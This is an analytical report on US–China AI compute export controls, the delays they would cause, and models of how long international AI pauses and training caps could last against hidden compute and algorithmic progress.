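Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sent them, so servers that pass through Malaysia appear only in China's figure. The gap includes ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments suggest that many contain AI chips.

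Renting through intermediaries may be harder. In Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access by Chinese labs. Companies are exploring sites in the United States and Europe through local entities without obvious Chinese ties, but industry insiders call this risky and say large enough clusters are hard to find. The Chinese developer Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware. Even 8,000 B200s would be about 24 times the rule's threshold, so Moonshot would need a licence or would have to hide that it was the tenant.

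Suppliers and lenders can also stop projects before officials decide anything. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to Southeast Asia, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance. In the first months, this caution could extend the rule's effect beyond that of its licensing decisions alone.

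### Why the simple formula gives a shorter delay

If China's compute doubled every year and rented chips always made up a third of its large clusters, the earlier delay formula would give a 7-month delay for a rule that stopped all renting. That averages 0.7 months per 10 percentage points of reach, well below ChinaTalk's figure.

Growth in renting could explain the difference. IFP expected rented compute in large clusters to grow 2.8-fold in 2027 and the rest to grow by two thirds. If those rates continued through 2028, the rented share would rise from a third to 58 percent without the rule, so ending renting would remove a growing share of the baseline.

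| Reach | Delay with a constant rented share | Delay with a rising rented share | ChinaTalk's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 months | 2.4 months | 2.8 months |
| 50% | 3.2 months | 5.2 months | 5.5 months |
| 75% | 5.0 months | 8.8 months | 8.3 months |
| 100% | 7.0 months | 13.6 months | 11 months |

The third column is close to ChinaTalk's slope, but ChinaTalk may not have assumed the same growth. A constant share of one third would give a similar average slope if China's compute doubled only every 19 months.

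Even without the rule, renting might also have grown more slowly than IFP expected. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, though existing leases could continue. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, before the rule came out. If such changes had limited renting to doubling each year, a rule that stopped half of it would cause a delay of 4.8 months instead of 5.2. The difference is small because, although the rule would remove less compute, China would take longer to replace each lost chip.

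The delay depends more on how much of China's compute is rented today. ChinaTalk put that share at 40 percent in the week the rule came out, then at 20 percent in the new model about a week later. The consultancy Hutong Research estimates about 30 percent, according to The Straits Times. If the rule ended all renting and the rest of China's compute doubled every year, the delay would be 8.8 months with a 40 percent share, 6.2 months with 30 percent, and 3.9 months with 20 percent.

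ChinaTalk's model also leaves out the foundry part of the November rule. Tom's Hardware puts the total supply of Chinese AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, including about 1 million made overseas. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to companies including ByteDance and Baidu. If those chips never arrive, the whole rule will delay China longer than the remote-access provision alone would.

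Early reports from companies suggest that the effects will be uneven. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects this six-month interval to grow to at least twelve months if it loses all its overseas compute, and that its next model could slip to around the middle of 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas sites more than other developers do. A moderate delay for China as a whole could therefore include very long delays for a few companies.

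### Rhodium Group's four outcomes for 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies. In its transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent US compute through large American cloud providers. In its strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce controls on renting and smuggling, and withdraw the licences for H200 sales.

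Rhodium Group considers it necessary to stop smuggling and unregulated renting in both scenarios. The transactional scenario therefore still includes some controls, so the difference between the scenarios does not measure the total effect of US controls.

Under the transactional policy, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027. Projected spending is consistent with a ratio of about that size. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that the large US cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, 7.5 times as much as their Chinese counterparts.

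Under strict enforcement, the ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. Under the transactional policy it is 7 that year, so strict enforcement would have to leave China with 42 percent less compute. IFP expected China to rent 32 percent of its compute in 2027, so ending all rentals would raise the ratio only from 7 to about 10. The rest of the cut would have to come from reducing smuggling and legal imports. IFP estimated that US-designed chips would provide about 65 percent of China's compute that year, according to ServerNews, so a 42 percent cut is possible, but it would be difficult because chips already in China would keep running.

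By 2030, the result depends on whether China succeeds in expanding its own chip production:

| US–China compute ratio in 2030 | Weak Chinese production | Strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

The factors in this paragraph are calculated from these rounded figures. Compared with the transactional policy, strict enforcement multiplies the ratio by 3.4 if Chinese production is weak and by 1.7 if it is strong. Compared with weak production, strong production divides the ratio by 1.7 under the transactional policy and by 3.4 under strict enforcement. Policy and production therefore have equal average effects, each with a geometric mean of about 2.4.

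The average effects of policy and production are equal only because two of the outcomes round to 5. If the transactional outcome with weak production were 4.6 and the strict outcome with strong production were 5.4, policy would change the outcome by an average factor of 2.6 and production by 2.2. If those two values were swapped, production would have the larger effect.

### Do the production cases match?

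The table is a fair comparison only if "weak" and "strong" mean the same Chinese production in both rows. Rhodium Group describes the transactional outcomes by whether China scales up production successfully, and the strict outcomes by whether the expansion is weak or optimistic. Turning the ratios upside down provides a partial check:

| China's compute as a share of US compute in 2030 | Weak production | Strong production | Difference |
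|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 20% | 33% | 13 points |
| Strict enforcement | 6% | 20% | 14 points |

Strong production adds almost the same amount of compute in both rows, as expected if Rhodium Group used the same production cases and the same US stock. Rounding makes this check weak, because a ratio of 3 could stand for anything from 2.5 to 3.5, so the 13 points could be anywhere between 6 and 22.

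The same table shows why policy and production seem to interact so strongly. Each adds about 14 percentage points to China's share of compute, regardless of the other. But the compute ratio has China's compute in the denominator, so adding the same number of chips changes the ratio more when China has few. If the four outcomes are weighted equally, the interaction accounts for 20 percent of the variance in the ratio, 8 percent of the variance in its logarithm, and almost none of the variance in China's share.

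The 14 points can also help test whether the strong case is plausible. If US compute starts at 26 million H100e at the end of 2026 and doubles every year, it reaches 416 million by the end of 2030. Strong production would then have to give China almost 60 million H100e more than weak production. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which suggests a total of roughly 20 to 30 million from all Chinese companies over 2028–2030. That would be enough for Rhodium Group's strong case only if US compute grew by about 50 to 60 percent a year. If US compute keeps doubling, the strong case would be very unlikely.

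The transactional ratio may also double count some chips. If American cloud providers served Chinese customers from data centres in the United States, the same chips would count as both US and Chinese compute, and the ratio would overstate the compute that American companies could use themselves.

### The same outcomes in months

With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, as in the earlier conversion, the four ratios correspond to these capability lags:

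| Capability lag in 2030 | Weak production | Strong production |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7.5 months | 5.1 months |
| Strict enforcement | 13.3 months | 7.5 months |

The highest ratio is almost six times the lowest, but the longest lag is only 2.6 times the shortest. All four lags are probably about two months too long, because the formula overestimates today's lag by that much. Correcting for this would not change the differences between them.

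Expressing Rhodium Group's ratios as compute delays makes them easier to compare with ChinaTalk's result. The middle row below shows how much earlier China would have reached its 2030 level of compute under the transactional policy, assuming US compute doubles every year.

| What strict enforcement adds in 2030 | Weak production | Strong production |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 3.4 times as high | 1.7 times as high |
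| Compute delay | 18 months | 6 months |
| Capability lag | 5.7 months | 2.4 months |

These delays come from controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales together. ChinaTalk's slope gives a delay of 11 months by 2028 from ending renting alone. The two projections are therefore broadly compatible if Chinese production stays weak, but if production is strong, most of the delay ChinaTalk projects for 2028 may be gone by 2030.

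Faster AI research would shrink the differences further. If effective compute grew 100-fold a year, all four lags would be between 3 and 7 months, although each month would represent more progress.

### Stricter enforcement and stronger production

Enforcing US controls can increase Chinese production, though the two-by-two table treats US policy and Chinese production as separate. The economist Haishi Li, quoted in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), says the controls have given Chinese chipmakers the whole Chinese market.

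In the extreme case, production is strong if the United States enforces the controls strictly and weak under the transactional policy. The ratio in 2030 is then 5 under either policy, so strict enforcement gains nothing that year. It would still have given the United States a higher ratio in earlier years, 12 instead of 7 in 2027. But if the trends from 2027 to 2030 continued for another year, the ratio would fall to 3.7 under strict enforcement and 4.5 under the transactional policy.

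A partial response is more likely. If strict enforcement raised the chance of strong production from 30 to 60 percent, the geometric mean of the ratio in 2030 would be 8.2 under strict enforcement and 4.3 under the transactional policy. Enforcement would still almost double the ratio, compared with a 2.7-fold increase if it had no effect on production.

Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. ServerNews reports that Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to Hindustan Times. If the training succeeds, it would show that Chinese chips can handle frontier training, but Huawei would still need enough memory to make the chips in large numbers.

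The importance of these effects depends on when a compute lead would be most valuable. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think the United States has limited time to use its compute lead. If the decisive period is 2027, Chinese factories have little time to respond, and strict enforcement adds about 2.5 months to the lag. If the effects of self-improvement are gradual, Chinese production and the outcomes for 2030 and later matter more.

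### Retaliation and reversals

Both of Rhodium Group's scenarios assume a consistent US policy, but Rhodium considers an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two most likely. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House to keep the United States from fully committing to either policy.

Events in November 2026 support that expectation. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia over his links to an executive at Megaspeed, and the government issued the remote-access rule days later. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, a decision ChinaTalk attributes to pressure from Trump. The same day, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, which restricts their access to US technology.

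Even a modest annual risk of reversal adds up over several years. If there were a 20 percent chance each year that the government would allow renting again, the ban would have a 64 percent chance of lasting two years and a 41 percent chance of lasting four. A reversal could also quickly undo much of the delay, because data-centre operators abroad would still have chips to rent out.

Retaliation could slow US compute growth as well. If Beijing restricted materials that chipmakers outside China need, and US compute grew by 80 percent a year for three years instead of doubling each year, a ratio of 17 would fall to about 12. The ratio would fall further if Chinese companies also diverted more chips or received more state support.

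An inconsistent policy could do worse than either consistent one. Rhodium Group expects China to keep pursuing self-reliance whatever the US does. If the threat of controls led China to build more factories while weak enforcement let its companies keep renting and smuggling chips, China would have both strong domestic production and access to American chips. The closest case in Rhodium Group's figures is the transactional outcome with strong Chinese production, where the US lead is only threefold.

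## How long a pause or training cap lasts when foreign compute grows

If the leader pauses, how long it stays ahead depends on how fast others can advance with the compute they have. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That is roughly China's current lag, so the estimate implies that the company would keep advancing at its current pace after the United States stopped.

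### One country pausing alone

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that the follower would slow down, because part of its progress comes from the leader. The model measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI systems automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field. With F for the leader's capability and F_B for the follower's, the follower's speed is

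a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B) ÷ φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B).

| Term | Meaning | Value in the calibration |
|---|---|---|
| a | The follower's own research speed at the outset, with models at level 0 | 0.0016 a month |
| e^(γt) | Growth in research capacity as compute grows | Doubles every 12 months |
| φ(F_B) ÷ φ(0) | The speed-up from using better models in research | 1 at level 0, 10 at level 1 |
| δ × (F − F_B) | Diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader | 10.6% of the gap a month |

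Research capacity grows more slowly than compute. The follower's compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research.

At the start, the follower is six months behind the leader, a gap of 0.058 on this scale. Diffusion closes the gap by 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research by 0.0014, so diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. After the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, and the follower has to close the last part mostly through its own research. Catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lag.

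With constant research speed and no feedback from better models, the catch-up time simplifies to

ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

where u is diffusion divided by the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. The larger the share of its progress that a follower gets from the leader, the more the catch-up time exceeds the lag.

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the diffusion share they imply, which nobody has measured directly. In the simplified formula, a 12-month catch-up implies a diffusion share of 94 percent if the lag is four months and 58 percent if it is eight.

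A follower that starts six months behind, with the leader's compute but no diffusion, catches up in 4.4 months. Its own research speeds up as compute grows and doesn't slow down as the gap closes.

In this model, slower foreign compute growth only slightly extends how long a lone leader can pause. If the follower's compute doubles every 12 months instead of every 6, the leader can pause for 13.4 months instead of 12. Halving diffusion extends the pause to 15.2 months. Both results follow from the assumption that the follower depends heavily on diffusion. A follower that relied on its own chips would lose more from slower compute growth.

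The leader could also slow down instead of stopping. At the point where the follower would catch up, diffusion is zero and both sides have equally good models to help them. The leader therefore stays ahead if it puts at least as much compute into research as the follower does. In the calibration, this requires 0.86 percent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 percent at full speed, because the follower does research as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. At the national compute ratio of 5.7 calculated earlier for the United States and China, the minimum is about 9 percent of the leader's compute.

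A 12-month pause that the leader spends on safety research lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. This assumes that the first country to reach level 1 also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower's development continues to the end, the probability falls only from 99 to 94 percent. The case for a unilateral pause therefore depends far more on that assumption than on a month or two of extra lead.

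### Why the response window shrinks during a mutual pause

If both countries pause and comply, neither gains on the other. The danger is that one secretly restarts. In the agreement Gan studies, both stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research and keep installing chips. The response window is the time the follower would need after a secret restart to reach the level at which the leader paused, minus the time the leader would need to restart its own programme.

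The gap between the two countries stays at 0.058 throughout, but after 24 months the follower has 16 times as much compute, so its own research would start at 0.0056 a month instead of 0.0014. Diffusion would start at the same speed as before.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time after a secret restart | Findings a month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 |
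| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 |

An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation is fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later, even though neither side's models have changed. A government that tracked only the capability gap would not notice that its inspections had become too slow.

The last column comes from a small game. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other side doesn't respond in time. If inspectors find the violation in time, the other side restarts and both countries race. With p for the chance of a timely finding, cheating does not pay on average if

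3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5,

which requires p to be at least 32 percent. Inspectors make findings at an average rate of m a month, so for a window of w months p equals 1 − e^(−mw), and m has to be at least 0.383 ÷ w. Halving the window doubles the monitoring.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. That limits m to 0.0556, so the shortest catch-up time the agreement can survive is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months. Catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but each country would lose more from the monitoring than it gains from cooperating.

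This is a weak standard of deterrence, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Raising the chance of catching cheating in time to 90 percent takes six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for even on the first day.

### What lengthens or shortens a mutual pause

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time and recalculates the last month in which both countries would still take part.

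| Assumption | Last month |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Going from level 0 to level 1 at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

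Halving the monitoring cost shrinks the critical window to 3.45 months. The agreement then lasts until too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer, which raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will spend more on monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

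A slower takeoff (the passage from level 0 to level 1) barely changes the date, partly because the test keeps the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up fixed and refits the rest of the model to them. But the pause achieves less, leaving a 10.3 percent probability of catastrophe after 36 months instead of 2.3 percent.

Foreign compute growth matters much more here than it did for a leader pausing alone, because it builds up over the whole pause before anyone cheats. The calibration assumes compute quadruples every year, while the April and October counts of China's compute, if comparable, would imply a doubling about every 13 months. Solving the equation again with a 12-month doubling and everything else unchanged gives a last month of about 42, after the pause has ended. If the agreement also stopped both sides from adding chips, catch-up time would stay at about 15 months throughout the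 pause. For a similar reason, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow limits on yearly chip production, to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing.

The follower's starting stock pushes the result the other way. A follower that does research as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute faces a compute ratio of 58, far above any published US lead over China. Gan also tests followers that depend less on diffusion and more on their own research. Since research speed varies with the square root of compute, squaring the relative research speeds in those tests gives the compute ratios they imply:

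| Implied compute ratio | Diffusion's share of initial progress | Catch-up time at the start | Last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 14 | 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 6 | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0% | 6.0 months | Never possible |
| 1 | 0% | 4.4 months | Never possible |

The October count of all the compute China can use implies a ratio of about 6. With that ratio and a 12-month doubling time, the equation puts the last month at about month 9. Rhodium Group projects ratios from 3 to 17 for 2030, depending on US policy and Chinese production, so export controls before a pause could also lengthen it.

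These dates are not forecasts. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values the two governments place on survival and control, and the other payoffs are also illustrative. The result changes if the assumed risks are replaced with those of the model's own scenario. A race is then so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a violation, so its threat to restart isn't credible until safety research has made racing survivable. The agreement becomes possible at month 6.1 and stops being possible at month 10.4. If the scenario's risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the agreement lasts barely more than a day.

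The leader can cheat too, but Gan keeps the follower's time to respond fixed at 12 months. If that time also shrinks as the leader adds compute, and a secret lead becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

Reaching the leader's frozen level may also not be decisive. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches level 1 first, at month 39.6. The game fits a world where a temporary lead is itself dangerous, for example because a country can use it before the other recovers.

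### Training caps and better algorithms

Better algorithms weaken a training cap even if nobody gets more chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Models that existed before the agreement could receive up to 10²³ operations of further training. The 10²⁴ cap is below the 2025 frontier, since DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

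Any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners of small clusters can therefore train modest models freely, but exceeding the cap on an unmonitored cluster would take too long to be practical.

To keep prohibiting the same capability, the limits would have to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach it. Published estimates of that decline range from threefold to 60-fold a year. At threefold, the training cap would reach today's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP after 4.2 years, and the largest unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to one after 2.5 years. At 60-fold, these changes would take about 13 months and 8 months. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers,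 which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

They therefore want to restrict research into more capable general AI, as well as training. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but expect the ban to affect few people, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute. They are partly concerned about sudden progress, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

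Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose that experts regularly revise the threshold, lowering it whenever a model matches earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less compute. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. But a revised limit constrains only developers whose compute is visible to inspectors.

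Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that the amount of untracked compute matters more than its share. If inspectors tracked 99 percent of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the other 1 percent would be 200,000 H100e, twice his upper figure of 100,000 chips for training a frontier model. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips alone, 660,000 H100e, is about 3 percent of the world's stock.

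A failed cap may also be impossible to restore. Barnett points out that a developer cannot prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a model. After someone trains a dangerous model, governments would have to control the much smaller clusters that can run it. He also sees no clear point of no return that could serve as a warning, because nobody knows in advance what a model trained with a given amount of compute can do. He recommends starting now to track chips and keep their production concentrated, before governments decide whether they want a cap.

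### How long until undeclared compute is enough?

Suppose a prohibited capability needs X units of compute today and a country has U units that inspectors don't know about. The shortfall is X ÷ U. If undeclared hardware grows at a continuous rate h and algorithms improve at a rate a, the country has Ue^(ht) after t years and needs only Xe^(−at). Setting the two equal gives

t = ln(shortfall) ÷ (h + a).

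For a 1,000-fold shortfall:

| Algorithms improve each year | Hidden hardware stays fixed | Hidden hardware doubles every year | Time lost to hidden growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 26 years | 7.2 years | 73% |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 39% |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 23% |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 14% |

Growth in hidden hardware matters most when algorithms advance slowly. At 60-fold progress, the cap fails within two years however fast hidden hardware grows. The 1.3-fold row is a hypothetical case in which research restrictions mostly work, and there hidden growth shortens the agreement by almost 19 years. Tracking new chips therefore gains a government little time unless the research restrictions work.

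The same is true of errors in the initial count. If the hidden stock is twice as large as inspectors believe and stays fixed, the cap fails 2.6 years earlier at 1.3-fold progress, about 8 months earlier at threefold, and 2 months earlier at 60-fold. A sudden discovery as large as the transformer would directly cut the shortfall from 1,000 to 139, and at threefold progress the cap would last 4.5 years instead of 6.3.

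The shortfall depends on which compute the forecaster counts. A training run that uses 100,000 H100s has 6,250 times as many chips as one unmonitored cluster of 16. Without more hardware, closing that gap would take 8 years if progress is threefold a year. The median estimate of all smuggled chips already exceeds 100,000, so there would be no shortfall if enough of them could work together. If inspectors found all but 1.5 percent of the smuggled chips, about 9,900 would remain. The shortfall would then be tenfold and last about two years at threefold progress a year, or 7 months at 60-fold.

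Both U and h depend on the agreement. Barnett warns that governments expecting a cap may stockpile chips before it begins, which would shrink the shortfall before the first inspection. But chips also wear out. If half of a hidden stock failed every four years and the country couldn't replace the failed chips, h would be negative, and the 6.3 years would become 7.5.

The formula assumes a fixed duration for the forbidden run. A developer that trains for twice as long needs half as many chips, which has the same effect as doubling the hidden stock.

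### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends a course of action for governments and is explicitly not a prediction. In its scenario, decisive US and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments reach an agreement in 2029, let AI advance under a shared, rising limit on capability, pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040.

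According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, both governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing chips, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. The technology for monitoring what the chips do would take another one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox say in a summary of the plan that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

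The plan estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. To account for cheating, it assumes that China hides the other 1.5 percent of its compute and uses it for the most dangerous AI it can build. It calculates that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

On the October count, 1.5 percent of China's compute is 69,000 H100e. If these chips could work together, and algorithms improved threefold a year, they could match a present-day 100,000-chip training run within about four months. The ten-year estimate must therefore refer to a much harder goal. Ten years of threefold annual progress would close a 59,000-fold shortfall, and 60-fold annual progress would close any plausible shortfall in that time. The estimate depends on how much compute a decisive system needs and on how well the agreement slows algorithmic progress. The declared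 programmes also keep advancing until 2035 with far more chips, which raises the level that a hidden project has to beat.

Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9-month pause in Gan's example, but the two cases differ in what compute a secret programme can use. In Gan's example, the follower secretly restarts its normal programme with all the compute added during the pause. If auditors can see what every declared chip is doing, a secret project can use only undeclared chips. New declared chips would still help a country that withdraws openly, so continued chip production would reduce the time the other side has to react.

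The plan's pause is not meant to last indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten gives the hidden compute as one reason and the gradual improvement of chips and algorithms as another. The biggest worry is that the agreement collapses. The START treaties limited US and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Scher and colleagues would accept a halt of decades because they doubt that anyone can make superintelligence safe on a schedule.

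### Does restraint hand the lead to rivals?

In the Plan A scenario, analysts tell the US government that if it slows AI alone, China will continue and gain a dangerous advantage. Barnett agrees that a state slowing down alone risks falling behind, and says lasting restraint therefore needs international verification. In Gan's model, a leader can hold back alone for about a year at most. The analysts' objection is a sound argument against a long unilateral pause.

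This argument is weaker against a mutual pause. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, describes Plan A as an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without fearing that the other will cut corners and race ahead. The reply to doubts that China would agree is that China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

In Gan's game, an enforced tie does make the follower easier to keep in the agreement. The game assumes that an agreement preserves the share of control each country would win in a race. If the leader's share is 55 percent, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement's last month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. If the agreement instead promises an even split, the same payoffs give a critical window of 7.0 months, and the agreement lasts until about month 18.

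This reduces the leader's gain from cooperating from 1.56 to 1.38. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US technological lead as one drawback of their proposal. They also warn that an agreement between the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before the next-closest country caught up, so other countries would have to join or lose access to chips.

Whether the trade is worth making depends mostly on how dangerous each government thinks a race would be. Of the baseline gain of 1.5, 0.9 comes from lower catastrophe risk and 0.6 from saved development costs. If both governments thought racing was no riskier than pausing, only the savings would remain, and cheating would become far more tempting. The critical window would then be 49 months, and no agreement would be possible even if the follower's compute were frozen.
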